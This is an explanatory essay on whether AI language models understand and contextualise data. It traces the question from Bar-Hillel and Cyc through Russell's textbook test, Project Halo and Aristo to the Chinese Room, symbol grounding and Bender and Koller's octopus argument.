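# Machine understanding of data: the open problem and the forecasts for solving it

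## What it means for a machine to understand and contextualise data

Machine understanding of data is a long-standing goal of artificial intelligence (AI). A system that reached it would work out what text, images or other records are about and use that knowledge. It would also place each item in context by establishing who produced it, when and why, and whether it is true. AI systems now take in far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and answer questions about nearly all of it, yet researchers still disagree on whether the systems understand it. They disagree partly about the machines and partly about what "understand" means. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) point out that their own field, cognitive neuroscience, has no agreed way to tell from behaviour how deeply even a person has understood a text.

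### How a language model takes in data

Most of the argument concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how they process a document. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and gives each fragment an identifying number. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that can represent several possible meanings at once. A mechanism called attention then adjusts each vector based on the text that came before. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. Finally, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come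 next.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this prediction over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The training procedure compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the right token a little more probable. Nobody marks which facts the network should keep. What the network retains from a document is spread across billions of weights as small changes, and it keeps no separate copy of the document. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, on human ratings of its output, and on problems where working through intermediate steps helps. Many current models also handle images, audio and video, which the software converts into tokens.

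When someone uses the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed. New material, such as a pasted contract or the results of a web search, enters through the context window, the stretch of tokens that the model can take into account while it answers. The context window holds the exact wording of this material, unlike the weights, which hold a blend of training data up to some past date. Once the exchange ends, the material has no further effect unless other software has saved it and feeds it back in.

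### Understanding

Understanding content here means having a model of what it is about that supports inferences, explanations and uses beyond the wording. The idea comes from the psychology of reading. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) reported that many researchers had come to treat building a coherent "situation model" as practically the same thing as comprehending a text. As Casto and colleagues use the term, a situation model represents the people and objects in a passage, where they are, what the people want, and how the events follow from one another in time and cause.

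*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) argues that test designers looked for questions that seemed hard without first settling what a reader should get out of the text. For short stories, it proposes that a machine should at least understand where things are, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. In its example, a dog called Rover runs out of the door on a rainy day, barks when he feels the rain, and runs back in. A full explanation of why he went back in requires the fact that it was raining, which the story supplies. It also requires several facts that the story leaves out: rain falls on things outdoors but not indoors, running to a place puts you there, and most dogs would rather stay dry. People who write test questions seldom ask about such facts because the answers seem too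 obvious, so a machine could lack them and still score well.

Inference can also join facts from separate documents. Poon, Christensen and colleagues, in *Machine Reading at the University of Washington*, imagine a system that reads in one place that kale contains calcium and in another that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis, and concludes that kale prevents osteoporosis, although no text says so. (The example is a little too good. Whether kale prevents osteoporosis depends on how much calcium a person absorbs from it, and a reader who understood the two sentences well would want to know that before agreeing.)

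Understanding also requires being able to apply knowledge to a task the text did not prepare for. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe human understanding as based on concepts, which are internal models of things and events that let people predict, generalise, draw analogies and explain themselves to others. For example, someone who has understood the manual for one pump can usually start repairing a different one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's test of what a machine can learn from a textbook also concerns this ability to transfer knowledge.

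A system that understands a fact should recognise it when the wording changes. If it has learned that kale contains calcium, it should recognise the same fact in "calcium is found in kale". *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) treats the ability to express a meaning in different forms as a sign that a model represents that meaning. Models can fail badly when the wording changes. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human scores on a test of choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. According to Mitchell and Krakauer, researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements gave away many of the answers, and when they removed those cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

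The opposite failure matters as much. A small change in wording can change the situation, and the answer should then change too. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 experiment by Tomer Ullman that used a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, correctly answered that a person who could not see inside would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often still gave the same answer. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared once the story stated that people can see through a transparent bag, which suggests that the errors came more from missing knowledge about bags than from missing knowledge about minds. These models are old, and the cases only illustrate the requirement.

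Stability under rewording is disputable evidence of understanding. Casto and colleagues count it as part of *shallow* understanding, a representation that rests only on patterns of language use. The brain's language areas respond similarly to paraphrases of a sentence, but they respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. On their account, deep understanding begins when other parts of the brain build models of the minds, objects and places described. This is a hypothesis, with strong evidence so far for only a few brain systems. Still, it gives a good reason to treat stability as necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

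### Contextualising

Contextualising a piece of data means working out its source, date, purpose, truth status and relation to other knowledge. A reader can understand a text and still fail to do this, as *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991) showed with people. Wineburg asked eight historians and eight able high school students to think aloud while they read documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fighting of the American Revolution. The students had little trouble finding the main idea or answering questions about the content. But when a school textbook put "rebels" in quotation marks and then called the same men "patriots", no student remarked on the shift. The historians ranked the textbook passage the least trustworthy of the eight documents, below an extract from a novel, partly because it contradicted eyewitness accounts from both sides. One of the best students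 ranked it the most trustworthy, saying it was "just reporting the facts".

Sixteen readers is a small sample, but one case suggests that knowledge of history did not fully explain the gap between the groups. One historian, a medievalist, could answer only a third of a short quiz on the Revolution, yet he still read each document by asking what its writer was trying to achieve.

Standard pretraining makes it harder than it could be for language models to learn to interpret a text in light of its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) observe that people take a text's source into account, while language models process all documents as equivalent samples. A joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore" and a biography of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, are processed in the same way. Gao and colleagues tried putting each document's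 web domain in front of it for the first 90 per cent of training and leaving it out for the rest. On average over ten tests, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched one trained without the domains on 50 per cent more text. Scrambled domains also worked, so the gain doesn't show that the model had learned which sites to trust. Gao and colleagues concluded that the labels mainly helped by grouping documents from the same source.

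Other results are mixed. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of models trained on news text, found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping such labels during pretraining, and suggested that publication dates could help with questions like "Who is the president?", whose right answer depends on the year. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that relying on such labels can make a model worse at working out what kind of text it is reading from a short passage.

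### One sentence in three places

Anyone who knows English and has used a road can infer a good deal from the words "the bridge is closed" without any context. The bridge normally carries traffic over something, it isn't carrying any now, somebody with the authority to close it probably did so, and drivers will have to go round. But these inferences depend on who is speaking to whom. Over a harbour radio, the same words can mean that a drawbridge is lowered, so cars can cross and tall ships cannot pass.

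Suppose a county highways department put out a notice in 2019 saying that a bridge was closed. A competent reader can be fairly sure that the bridge was shut then, because highways departments have little reason to invent closures. She can conclude almost nothing about the bridge today until she reads on. If the notice mentions resurfacing, the bridge has almost certainly been open again for years, but if it mentions cracks in the main supports, the bridge may no longer exist. To draw these conclusions, she has to know today's date, roughly how long different repairs take, and that old notices stay on the web long after they stop being true.

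If she reads the same words in a novel, she learns nothing about the roads she might drive on. The words are true within the story, so the characters need another way over the river, and she may suspect the author closed the bridge to send them somewhere in particular. If a character says them, she also has to consider whether that character is lying.

A driver who sees on a live traffic feed that a bridge is closed turns off at the next junction, because she knows the feed describes the present and is meant to redirect drivers. She also knows that feeds lag behind events, so if she can see cars crossing the bridge, she trusts what she sees over the feed.

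A language model can have difficulty distinguishing a notice that a bridge is closed from the same sentence in a novel, because pretraining presents both as the same few tokens. Only the surrounding words distinguish them, if the page kept those words. Today's data cannot be in the weights, since it did not exist when training ended, so it has to be supplied in the context window, preferably with the time attached. A model that answers "Is the bridge open?" from its weights alone may be using information from 2019.

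### Where the problem came from

The classic statement of the problem comes from early research on machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a little boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where children play. Readers immediately pick the enclosure because they know how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, which they can't learn from the grammar or the dictionary. The later Winograd Schema Challenge consists of sentences with a pronoun that can be resolved only with this kind of knowledge.

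Bar-Hillel was answering Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a program could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader, who already has the knowledge the text leaves out. His colleagues usually asked why the machine couldn't be given that knowledge too. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", and he thought the idea hopeless because what people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than ten, without having stored either fact. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody then had a serious proposal for making a machine infer the right ones at the right moment.

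Bar-Hillel argued that translating well takes knowledge of the world and that machines cannot have this knowledge. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Like Weaver's proposed method, a present-day language model uses the surrounding words, which are in its context window. It also uses whatever its weights retain about boxes and pens from other texts, a way of getting knowledge of the world that Bar-Hillel did not consider.

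In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to write down common knowledge by hand. Dunietz and colleagues credit Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's 1977 work with identifying causal chains, plans and goals as essential to following a story. That work used "scripts", stored outlines of familiar situations, such as a restaurant meal, from which a program could fill in steps that a story left out. A program with the restaurant script could infer that a customer who ordered and left a tip had probably eaten, but it could not make such inferences about situations for which nobody had written a script. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984, went further and aimed to enter common knowledge as statements in formal logic, many of them about things too obvious for a printed encyclopedia to mention.

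By 2006 Oren Etzioni and colleagues at the University of Washington wanted a program to understand text without human supervision and acquire its knowledge from the web. They called this machine reading. In his slides on the project, Etzioni lists Cyc, online games and volunteers as ways to gather the massive knowledge that AI needs, and concludes that the gathering has to be automatic. *Machine Reading & Open Information Extraction* (2011), a lecture based on his work, describes a system that reads a corpus C and combines the result with its background beliefs B to form a new set of beliefs B′.

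The systems that followed had to choose between depth and scale. TextRunner, as Poon and colleagues recount, extracted billions of facts from the web, but only shallow ones from simple sentences. A later system called LOFT gave more than six times as many correct answers as TextRunner to questions about biomedical papers, but could not handle nearly as much text. DARPA, the American defence research agency, also took up the idea. *The TextLearner System* describes a year-long DARPA project that built a reading program on top of Cyc's hand-made knowledge. A much larger DARPA programme began in 2009 with three teams. Israel, who led one of them, recalled in *Machine Reading* (2015) that DARPA had planned for the programme to run five years, but it lasted three.

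Pretraining has since met Etzioni's demand that machines gather knowledge automatically, but it does not produce a list of beliefs that anyone could check. There are now four competing views on whether the resulting systems understand what they read. The first is that machines will not really comprehend text until someone finds a basic idea that is still missing, which more data and computing power will not supply. The second is that words get their meaning from contact with the world through senses and action, so a system that has only text cannot fully understand it. The third is that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever the text describes, so training on prediction produces understanding. The fourth is that understanding comes in kinds and degrees, so it is more useful to ask what a system understands and how much.

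## The view that a conceptual breakthrough is missing

The best-known argument that machine reading still lacks a basic idea comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. He made it in an interview published as *Stuart J. Russell*, a chapter of Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Much of what Russell said there about the technology is now out of date, but the argument is still worth examining because events have since tested its claim about what kind of progress was needed.

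### Reading as the gate to the next leap

Once a machine can read, Russell told Ford, it can get through every book there is, and no person could manage even a small part of that. A general-purpose AI that got past a kindergarten reading level would therefore soon outdo anything people have done. With the unspoken steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. People have written down most of what humanity knows.
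2. A machine can go through text far faster than a person and hold on to more of it.
3. No machine yet reads, in the sense of getting knowledge out of text that it can reason with.
4. A machine that could read would soon know more than anyone, and could then do things that no person can.
5. Reading in this sense depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, and more data or computing power will not supply it.

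Russell's conclusion depends on something like the assumption that people have written down most of what they know, though he does not say so in the interview. This is roughly true of chemistry or tax law, but much less true of the everyday facts that writers leave out because every reader knows them. Even in chemistry there are gaps. In the early 2000s three teams tried to turn seventy pages of a chemistry textbook into formal logic. The team that had professional chemists from the start did best, and the organisers concluded that textbooks alone did not explain enough to build such a system. Russell allowed for some of this, since he expected that people would have to supply a lot of the knowledge in early general-purpose systems.

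Nobody now disputes that machines take in text faster than people do. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, wrote that language systems get through thousands of times more text in a few days than any human ever has, and in the same sentence called their understanding "brittle and often parrot-like". So a machine can have the speed without the reading. (Whether it can go on adding to what it knows after training, which researchers call continual learning, is a separate problem.)

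Knowing more does not guarantee being able to do more. Someone who knew everything in a library might still be bad at running a factory, and Russell thought that machines lacked other abilities besides reading. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, a later interview, he named four missing abilities: real understanding of language, building up concepts cumulatively, directing one's own thinking to what is useful, and planning over long periods. He called planning the most important. He also told Ford that machines might have superhuman tools for military or corporate strategy before they could read a complex text.

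The rest of the argument turns on whether machines could read in 2018, and on whether only a new idea could change that.

### The missing piece and the textbook test

Russell thought researchers had something to build on. They had known for decades how to write knowledge in formal languages and how to make a computer reason over it. His example was the software that monitors compliance with the nuclear test-ban treaty. People wrote out what geophysicists know about how tremors travel through the earth and how stations detect them. The program combines this with each day's readings to work out what happened, where, and whether it might have been a nuclear explosion. The software could not have learned its geophysics from a journal because, Russell said, nobody had a clear approach to turning ordinary language into knowledge in a form like this.

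A program called AURA illustrates such knowledge more simply. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes how it stored facts from science textbooks as graphs of linked concepts, with rules attached. One rule amounted to "any cell that has a nucleus is a eukaryotic cell". When a user described a cell with a nucleus and asked whether it was eukaryotic, the program created a sample cell, gave it the parts the user had listed, applied the rule and answered yes. The same rule would work for any cell a user described. But AURA did only the reasoning, after a biologist had read the textbook and drawn the graph.

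Russell proposed testing for the missing breakthrough by having a machine read a chemistry textbook and then solve "not multiple choice but real chemistry exam problems". It should solve them "for the right reasons", which he explained as showing the derivations and arguments that produced the answers. If the method was principled, the same machine should then manage textbooks of physics, biology and materials science. Ruling out multiple choice keeps a machine from passing by guesswork and elimination, and asking for reasons is meant to catch one that copies the answer from a similar problem it has seen before.

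When Ford asked for a prediction, Russell declined to give a date for general AI. He said breakthroughs of this sort "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", so nobody can predict when they will come by projecting the growth of either. He gave an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning, was annoyed by it, and thought of the neutron chain reaction about sixteen hours after Rutherford had spoken, by Russell's reckoning.

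The story shows that experts can be badly wrong when they say something will never happen. It is poor evidence about how long ideas usually take, because Russell chose it for being so quick. Szilard's idea also did not produce power by itself. The first reactor ran nine years later, in December 1942, and required hundreds of tons of graphite. Russell's 2022 essay gives a more balanced view, which he took from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years.

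Russell did not always refuse to make forecasts. When Ford pressed him, he said he expected general AI within his children's lifetime. In early 2020 he told Alex Woodson of the Carnegie Council that researchers had figured out vision in the 2010s and would figure out language in the 2020s, though not perfectly. His forecast about language has held up better than the argument that such forecasts are impossible.

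### Almanzo's wallet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion from a scene in Laura Ingalls Wilder's children's book *Farmer Boy*. They discuss it in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI* (2019). In the scene, nine-year-old Almanzo has found a wallet in the street and asks Mr Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it.

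Mr Thompson slaps his pocket because Almanzo's question makes him doubt that his wallet is there, which he had taken for granted. A person can usually tell by feeling the outside of a pocket whether there is a wallet inside, and people check urgently when they might have lost something that matters to them. Wilder states none of this. In November 2018, Marcus and Davis gave the scene to a leading question-answering model and asked four questions that were easier than why Mr Thompson slaps his pocket. The model got two right. When asked who had found the wallet, it wrongly named Mr Thompson.

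They held that a reader of this scene builds a "cognitive model" of the people, objects and events in it, much like the situation models of reading psychology. They argued that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could not do this. Such networks learn correlations and have no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, or to bring in background knowledge. For instance, Google Translate rendered "works" in "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays" with the French verb for a machine that functions, as if the telephone were the subject of the verb.

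"Deep learning is not going to solve this problem", they wrote. They were nearly as critical of the older, logic-based programs, which could build cognitive models but were bad at learning from data. Both approaches lacked common sense. They therefore saw a wider gap than Russell did, since he thought that most of the parts already existed and researchers had yet to combine them.

### DARPA's third wave

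DARPA made a related diagnosis part of its strategy, dividing the history of AI into three waves. According to Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, first-wave systems follow rules that engineers write, so they can reason about narrow problems but cannot learn. Second-wave systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They classify and predict well, but have "no contextual capability and minimal reasoning ability". Third-wave systems would build models that explain what they observe, and would learn and reason as they met new situations. DARPA called the third wave contextual adaptation.

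DARPA (2018) then announced a campaign called AI Next, worth more than $2 billion over several years. Its director, Steven Walker, said that training machines for every eventuality was costly and ultimately impossible, and that they needed to recognise new situations and adapt. The stated goal in DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* was machines that "understand and reason in context". The money covered existing programmes as well as new ones, with aims ranging from common-sense reasoning to faster vetting for security clearances, so only part of it was for third-wave research. The agency now lists the campaign as complete.

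The completed campaign did not produce third-wave AI, at least by DARPA's own assessment. In DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’* (2023), Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, placed ChatGPT in the second wave and said he had yet to see a successful example of the third. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) still placed the whole field in the second wave.

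These verdicts depend partly on Turek's definition of the third wave as a combination of rules and statistics. Under that definition, a language model that learns only from data belongs to the second wave, however well it handles context. But the second-wave description no longer fits in other respects. A model that can tell from the rest of a sentence whether a "bat" is an animal has some contextual capability, and one that solves a physics problem in steps has more than minimal reasoning ability.

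Turek's complaint about reliability has more substance. He thought the models were too unreliable for life-or-death decisions, and compared the way engineers were building AI to building a bridge by driving trucks over it to see whether it fell down. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, who ran the office, said that current AI was game-changing but struggled to be trustworthy, and that researchers sometimes could not say why it worked. DARPA is still trying to combine the two approaches. Its CLARA programme would put machine learning inside a reasoning system, and in 2026 bidders were asking whether language models qualified (DARPA, 2026).

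### From Project Halo to present-day models

Researchers attempted versions of Russell's test long before he proposed it. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) traces back to the 1970s the challenge of reading a textbook chapter and answering the questions at the end. The early attempts skipped the reading because their designers thought the hard part was solving the problems.

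Project Halo skipped it too. Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, started the project's pilot in 2002 as a first step towards a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences. The pilot was the attempt to put seventy pages of a chemistry textbook into logic. The three systems were then tested on a hundred new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high school students take for college credit. Gunning and colleagues report scores between 30 and 50 per cent. Specialists had also translated the questions into logic, so the systems did not have to read the textbook or the exam.

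The pilot came close to what Russell wanted in one respect, because three chemistry professors marked each answer for correctness and then, separately, for its explanation. The explanations scored lower. Some of those from the system built on Cyc, the hand-made store of common knowledge, were more than sixteen pages long.

One of the questions that defeated all three systems shows what "the right reasons" can involve. It asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and then whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut multiplies the acid's equilibrium constant by its concentration and takes the square root to get the concentration of hydrogen ions:

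√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

The shortcut gives a pH of about 7.4, which is slightly alkaline, but dissolving an acid in pure water cannot make it alkaline. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions that the water supplies, and counting them brings the pH to just under 7. A program could apply the shortcut correctly without detecting that the result was wrong.

AURA, the project's next system, let scientists enter the knowledge themselves after twenty hours of training. Its designers left out automatic reading of the textbook because they expected the project to be hard enough without it and did not believe that any automatic method could represent the material faithfully enough. The version built by the chemistry expert answered 18 per cent of all the new chemistry questions, partly because the expert had fitted the knowledge too closely to a set of sample questions. The biology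 expert's version answered more than 40 per cent of the biology questions, but the expert had spent about 600 hours on 44 pages.

Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took exam questions as the examiners had written them. In 2016 the best system had scored 59.3 per cent on an eighth-grade science exam, meant for pupils of about fourteen. Three years later Clark and colleagues reported that Aristo scored 91.6 per cent on New York's eighth-grade exam and more than 83 per cent on the exam for the final year of high school. Aristo combined eight methods, several of which searched for or reasoned over stored facts, but two language models contributed most to its performance. The program gave these models each question along with stored sentences that seemed relevant, so nobody had to write the science out in logic.

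Aristo would not have qualified for the exam under Russell's rules. It answered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade paper, and Clark and colleagues did not claim that it reasoned as a person would. They did test whether it relied on shortcuts. A model trained on the answer options alone scored 38 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. When they added four more wrong options, chosen to mislead Aristo, its scores fell by only about 10 per cent.

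They also examined thirty of Aristo's mistakes. The program had found good support for the right answer in only four of them. In one of the four, it had found a sentence saying that people often measure distances to the stars in light years, but it chose astronomical units, which suit distances within the solar system. In more than half of the thirty, it had found nothing that supported the right answer, so it failed more often at finding a helpful sentence than at using one.

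Later language models answered the kind of written questions that Aristo had skipped. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on the AP chemistry exam, which Halo's questions had imitated, and the score included written answers. Models from 2025 and 2026 write out full derivations for university problems.

Much of this improvement came from larger networks, more text and more computing power, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's statement that such things had nothing to do with the breakthroughs he was waiting for. New ideas also mattered a good deal, such as the attention mechanism and training on problems that reward intermediate steps. They could be cited in Russell's defense, but neither is a method for turning language into logical structures, which he had asked for, and language models built around attention already existed when his interview came out.

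### What remains of "for the right reasons"

Russell asked for a machine that learns chemistry from a textbook. Current models have trained on many textbooks, past exam papers and their solutions, so a high score may come as much from the solutions as from the textbooks. AURA's chemistry expert had encountered a smaller version of the same problem by preparing for the sample questions. A stricter test would use unpublished problems and a textbook on a subject new to the model.

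It is harder to tell whether the reasons a language model gives are the ones that led to its answer. The Halo systems built their explanations from the same chain of rules that had produced their answers. A sixteen-page explanation may have been unreadable, but it recorded how the program reached its answer. A language model writes a short, clear derivation for a chemistry question, but nothing in its training guarantees that the derivation led to the answer. The model may have reached the answer another way and produced plausible working to go with it.

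An examiner need not care whether a model has the right reasons for its answer, and examiners hold human students to no higher standard. The reasons start to matter when the problem changes. A model that has learned only what correct working usually looks like will use the shortcut on dilute phenol and give an alkaline pH for an acid. One practical test is therefore to alter a problem until the usual working gives the wrong answer, and see whether the model detects the error.

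Marcus and Davis made a blunter prediction than Russell's, and it has held up less well. They wrote that nobody could ask a deep learning system what would have happened if Mr Thompson had felt a bulge in his pocket, because such questions were "not even part of the paradigm". People now routinely ask language models, which are deep learning systems, questions like this and mostly get sensible answers.

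Marcus and Davis replied to this sort of evidence in a footnote. While they were editing the book, Google Translate began to translate the sentence about the electrician correctly. When they removed the full stop or changed "electrician" to "engineer", the old mistake came back. They argued that such problems would probably keep appearing as long as the basic method stayed the same. This is a fair warning against reading too much into one corrected example, but it has less force once mistakes become rare across a very wide range of texts. Marcus has not conceded, and has since made a public bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027.

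In his 2022 essay, Russell still thought it "overly optimistic" to suppose that more data or computing power would be enough. He expected the field to move back over the following decade towards systems built on logic and probability, made of separate parts with clearly defined meanings. Deep learning would connect these parts to raw data. He acknowledged that by no means everyone shared this view. He also said that a machine could learn the parts, so people need not build them by hand.

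That prediction has until about 2032 to come true. Developers still use large networks trained on raw text. But language models now regularly turn a problem stated in words into a computer program or a formal proof, which ordinary software then runs or checks. This is close to what Russell said in 2018 was missing, a way to get from language to structures that a machine can reason over. If this counts, he was largely right about what a reading machine would have to produce but wrong about where the ability would come from, since the models acquired it through training on large amounts of data.

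## The view that text alone is not enough

Russell, Marcus and Davis thought that machines lacked a method for getting knowledge out of text. Other critics think that text does not contain everything a reader needs, so no method of processing it could be enough. Philosophers have argued this on the grounds that meaning requires some connection between words and things. Engineers have argued it from the limits of text as data, and propose training machines on video and on the results of the machines' own actions. The two arguments are largely independent. Someone who thinks a chatbot's words are meaningless in some deep sense could still expect it to do most office work, and someone who thinks its words mean the same as a person's could still doubt its ability to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

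### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) challenged some researchers' claim that Roger Schank's script-based programs literally understood stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program like Schank's could answer no, although the story doesn't say. Searle tested the claim by imagining that he did the program's work himself.

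Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols across the batches by shape. Unknown to him, the batches are a script about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, and the symbols he sends back are the answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the story either.

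Critics at Berkeley, where Searle taught, replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese as a whole. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger.

This answer isn't decisive, because the man can report only what he himself understands, and the dispute is about whether a process running on his memory could understand something that he doesn't. Rules good enough to handle any question about the story would have to reflect that people don't usually eat burned food or pay for it. If understanding means having a model of the content that supports inferences beyond the wording, the memorised system may well have some. But Searle meant what philosophers call intentionality, a mental state's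 being about something, as a thought can be about a hamburger. He agreed that understanding comes in degrees, and said that he understood French less well than English and German less well than French. But he put the computer's understanding at zero, the same as an adding machine's.

Searle did not think that giving machines senses would help them understand, although his Chinese Room argument is often cited in favour of doing so. When critics at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, he replied that the camera would only pass more symbols into the room. In his view, a machine could think only if it had causal powers equal to those of a brain, and no program could supply them. If his argument is right, a robot trained on video would understand no more than a chatbot.

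### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) turned Searle's complaint into a problem that engineers might solve. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the machine itself instead of only for the people who interpret its output. He compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. An adult who already spoke English might eventually decipher the dictionary because she would know what sorts of things people talk about, but a first-time learner would have nothing to start from.

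Harnad's solution was to ground some of the words directly. A neural network would learn to sort sensory input into categories, such as horses and stripes, and the names of these categories would become the basic symbols. The machine could then combine them to build other meanings. If it was told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. The symbols would not have a separate module, and how the machine used them would depend on the underlying sensory categories as well as on the symbols' arbitrary shapes.

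*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his problem only at symbolic AI, which works by applying rules to symbols, while Searle's argument also covered neural networks. Language models don't fit Harnad's description very well, because the vector for "horse" isn't an arbitrary token. Its values put it near "pony" and far from "invoice". But a model trained only on text gets all of these values from how words occur together, so the learner with the dictionary still seems a fair comparison.

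### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of the argument against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing the islands, learns to predict one person's replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It manages small talk well enough, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to use some sticks in self-defence, the octopus has no idea what to suggest, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

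Behind the story is an argument with three premises:

1. A language model trained only on text has access only to the *form* of language, meaning the marks or sounds themselves.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, namely what the speaker intends to communicate.
3. Form alone does not give a learner enough to work out that relation.

Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the intent it serves. The training data contain many examples of *e* but none of *i*.

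The bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction of how language models behave. Today's models give sensible advice about bears because they learn from what many people have written about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Another version of the test is harder to rebut. In it, the octopus has to pick out a coconut from several objects in front of it. Knowing which words usually appear near "coconut" won't help if the octopus doesn't know what any of those words refer to.

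Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Felix Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, accept that the octopus would fail to find the coconut. But in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they reject the premise that meaning is a relation to something outside language, which they say Bender and Koller assumed without showing. Many meaningful words, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", have no object to refer to. Even for ordinary objects, they argue, the things a word refers to don't determine what it means. Postage stamps could be made of clear glass or exist only as entries in an online system, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People would recognise all of these as stamps because somebody pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered.

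This account, known as conceptual role theory, holds that the meaning of "stamp" lies in its connections with "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and that a learner can pick up such connections from text. Whether a model has done so depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so knowing what it trained on isn't enough to tell. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, so the octopus knows something about coconuts but not everything, much as people knew something about water before they discovered that it was H₂O.

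Bender and Koller defined meaning by what speakers intend, but most of Piantadosi and Hill's reply concerns what words refer to, so it only partly addresses their argument. Piantadosi and Hill discuss intentions more briefly, saying that a model's words express its internal representations and that large models probably do some implicit planning. A more recent paper, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), argues that words need the right kind of intention behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models have no intentions of that kind.

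Conceptual role theory also has the well-known difficulty that the same web of relations can fit more than one set of things. A learner might know that orange lies between red and yellow, and where every other colour lies relative to the rest, without knowing which colour is which. In one of two relevant studies that Piantadosi and Hill cite, a model trained on text recovered much of the arrangement of the colours. In the other, a few examples connecting words with real things were enough to match a model's arrangement to the world. Colour is a small and simple subject, so this may not generalise. If it does, text can supply most of the structure, and a learner needs only a little contact with the world to attach it to the right things.

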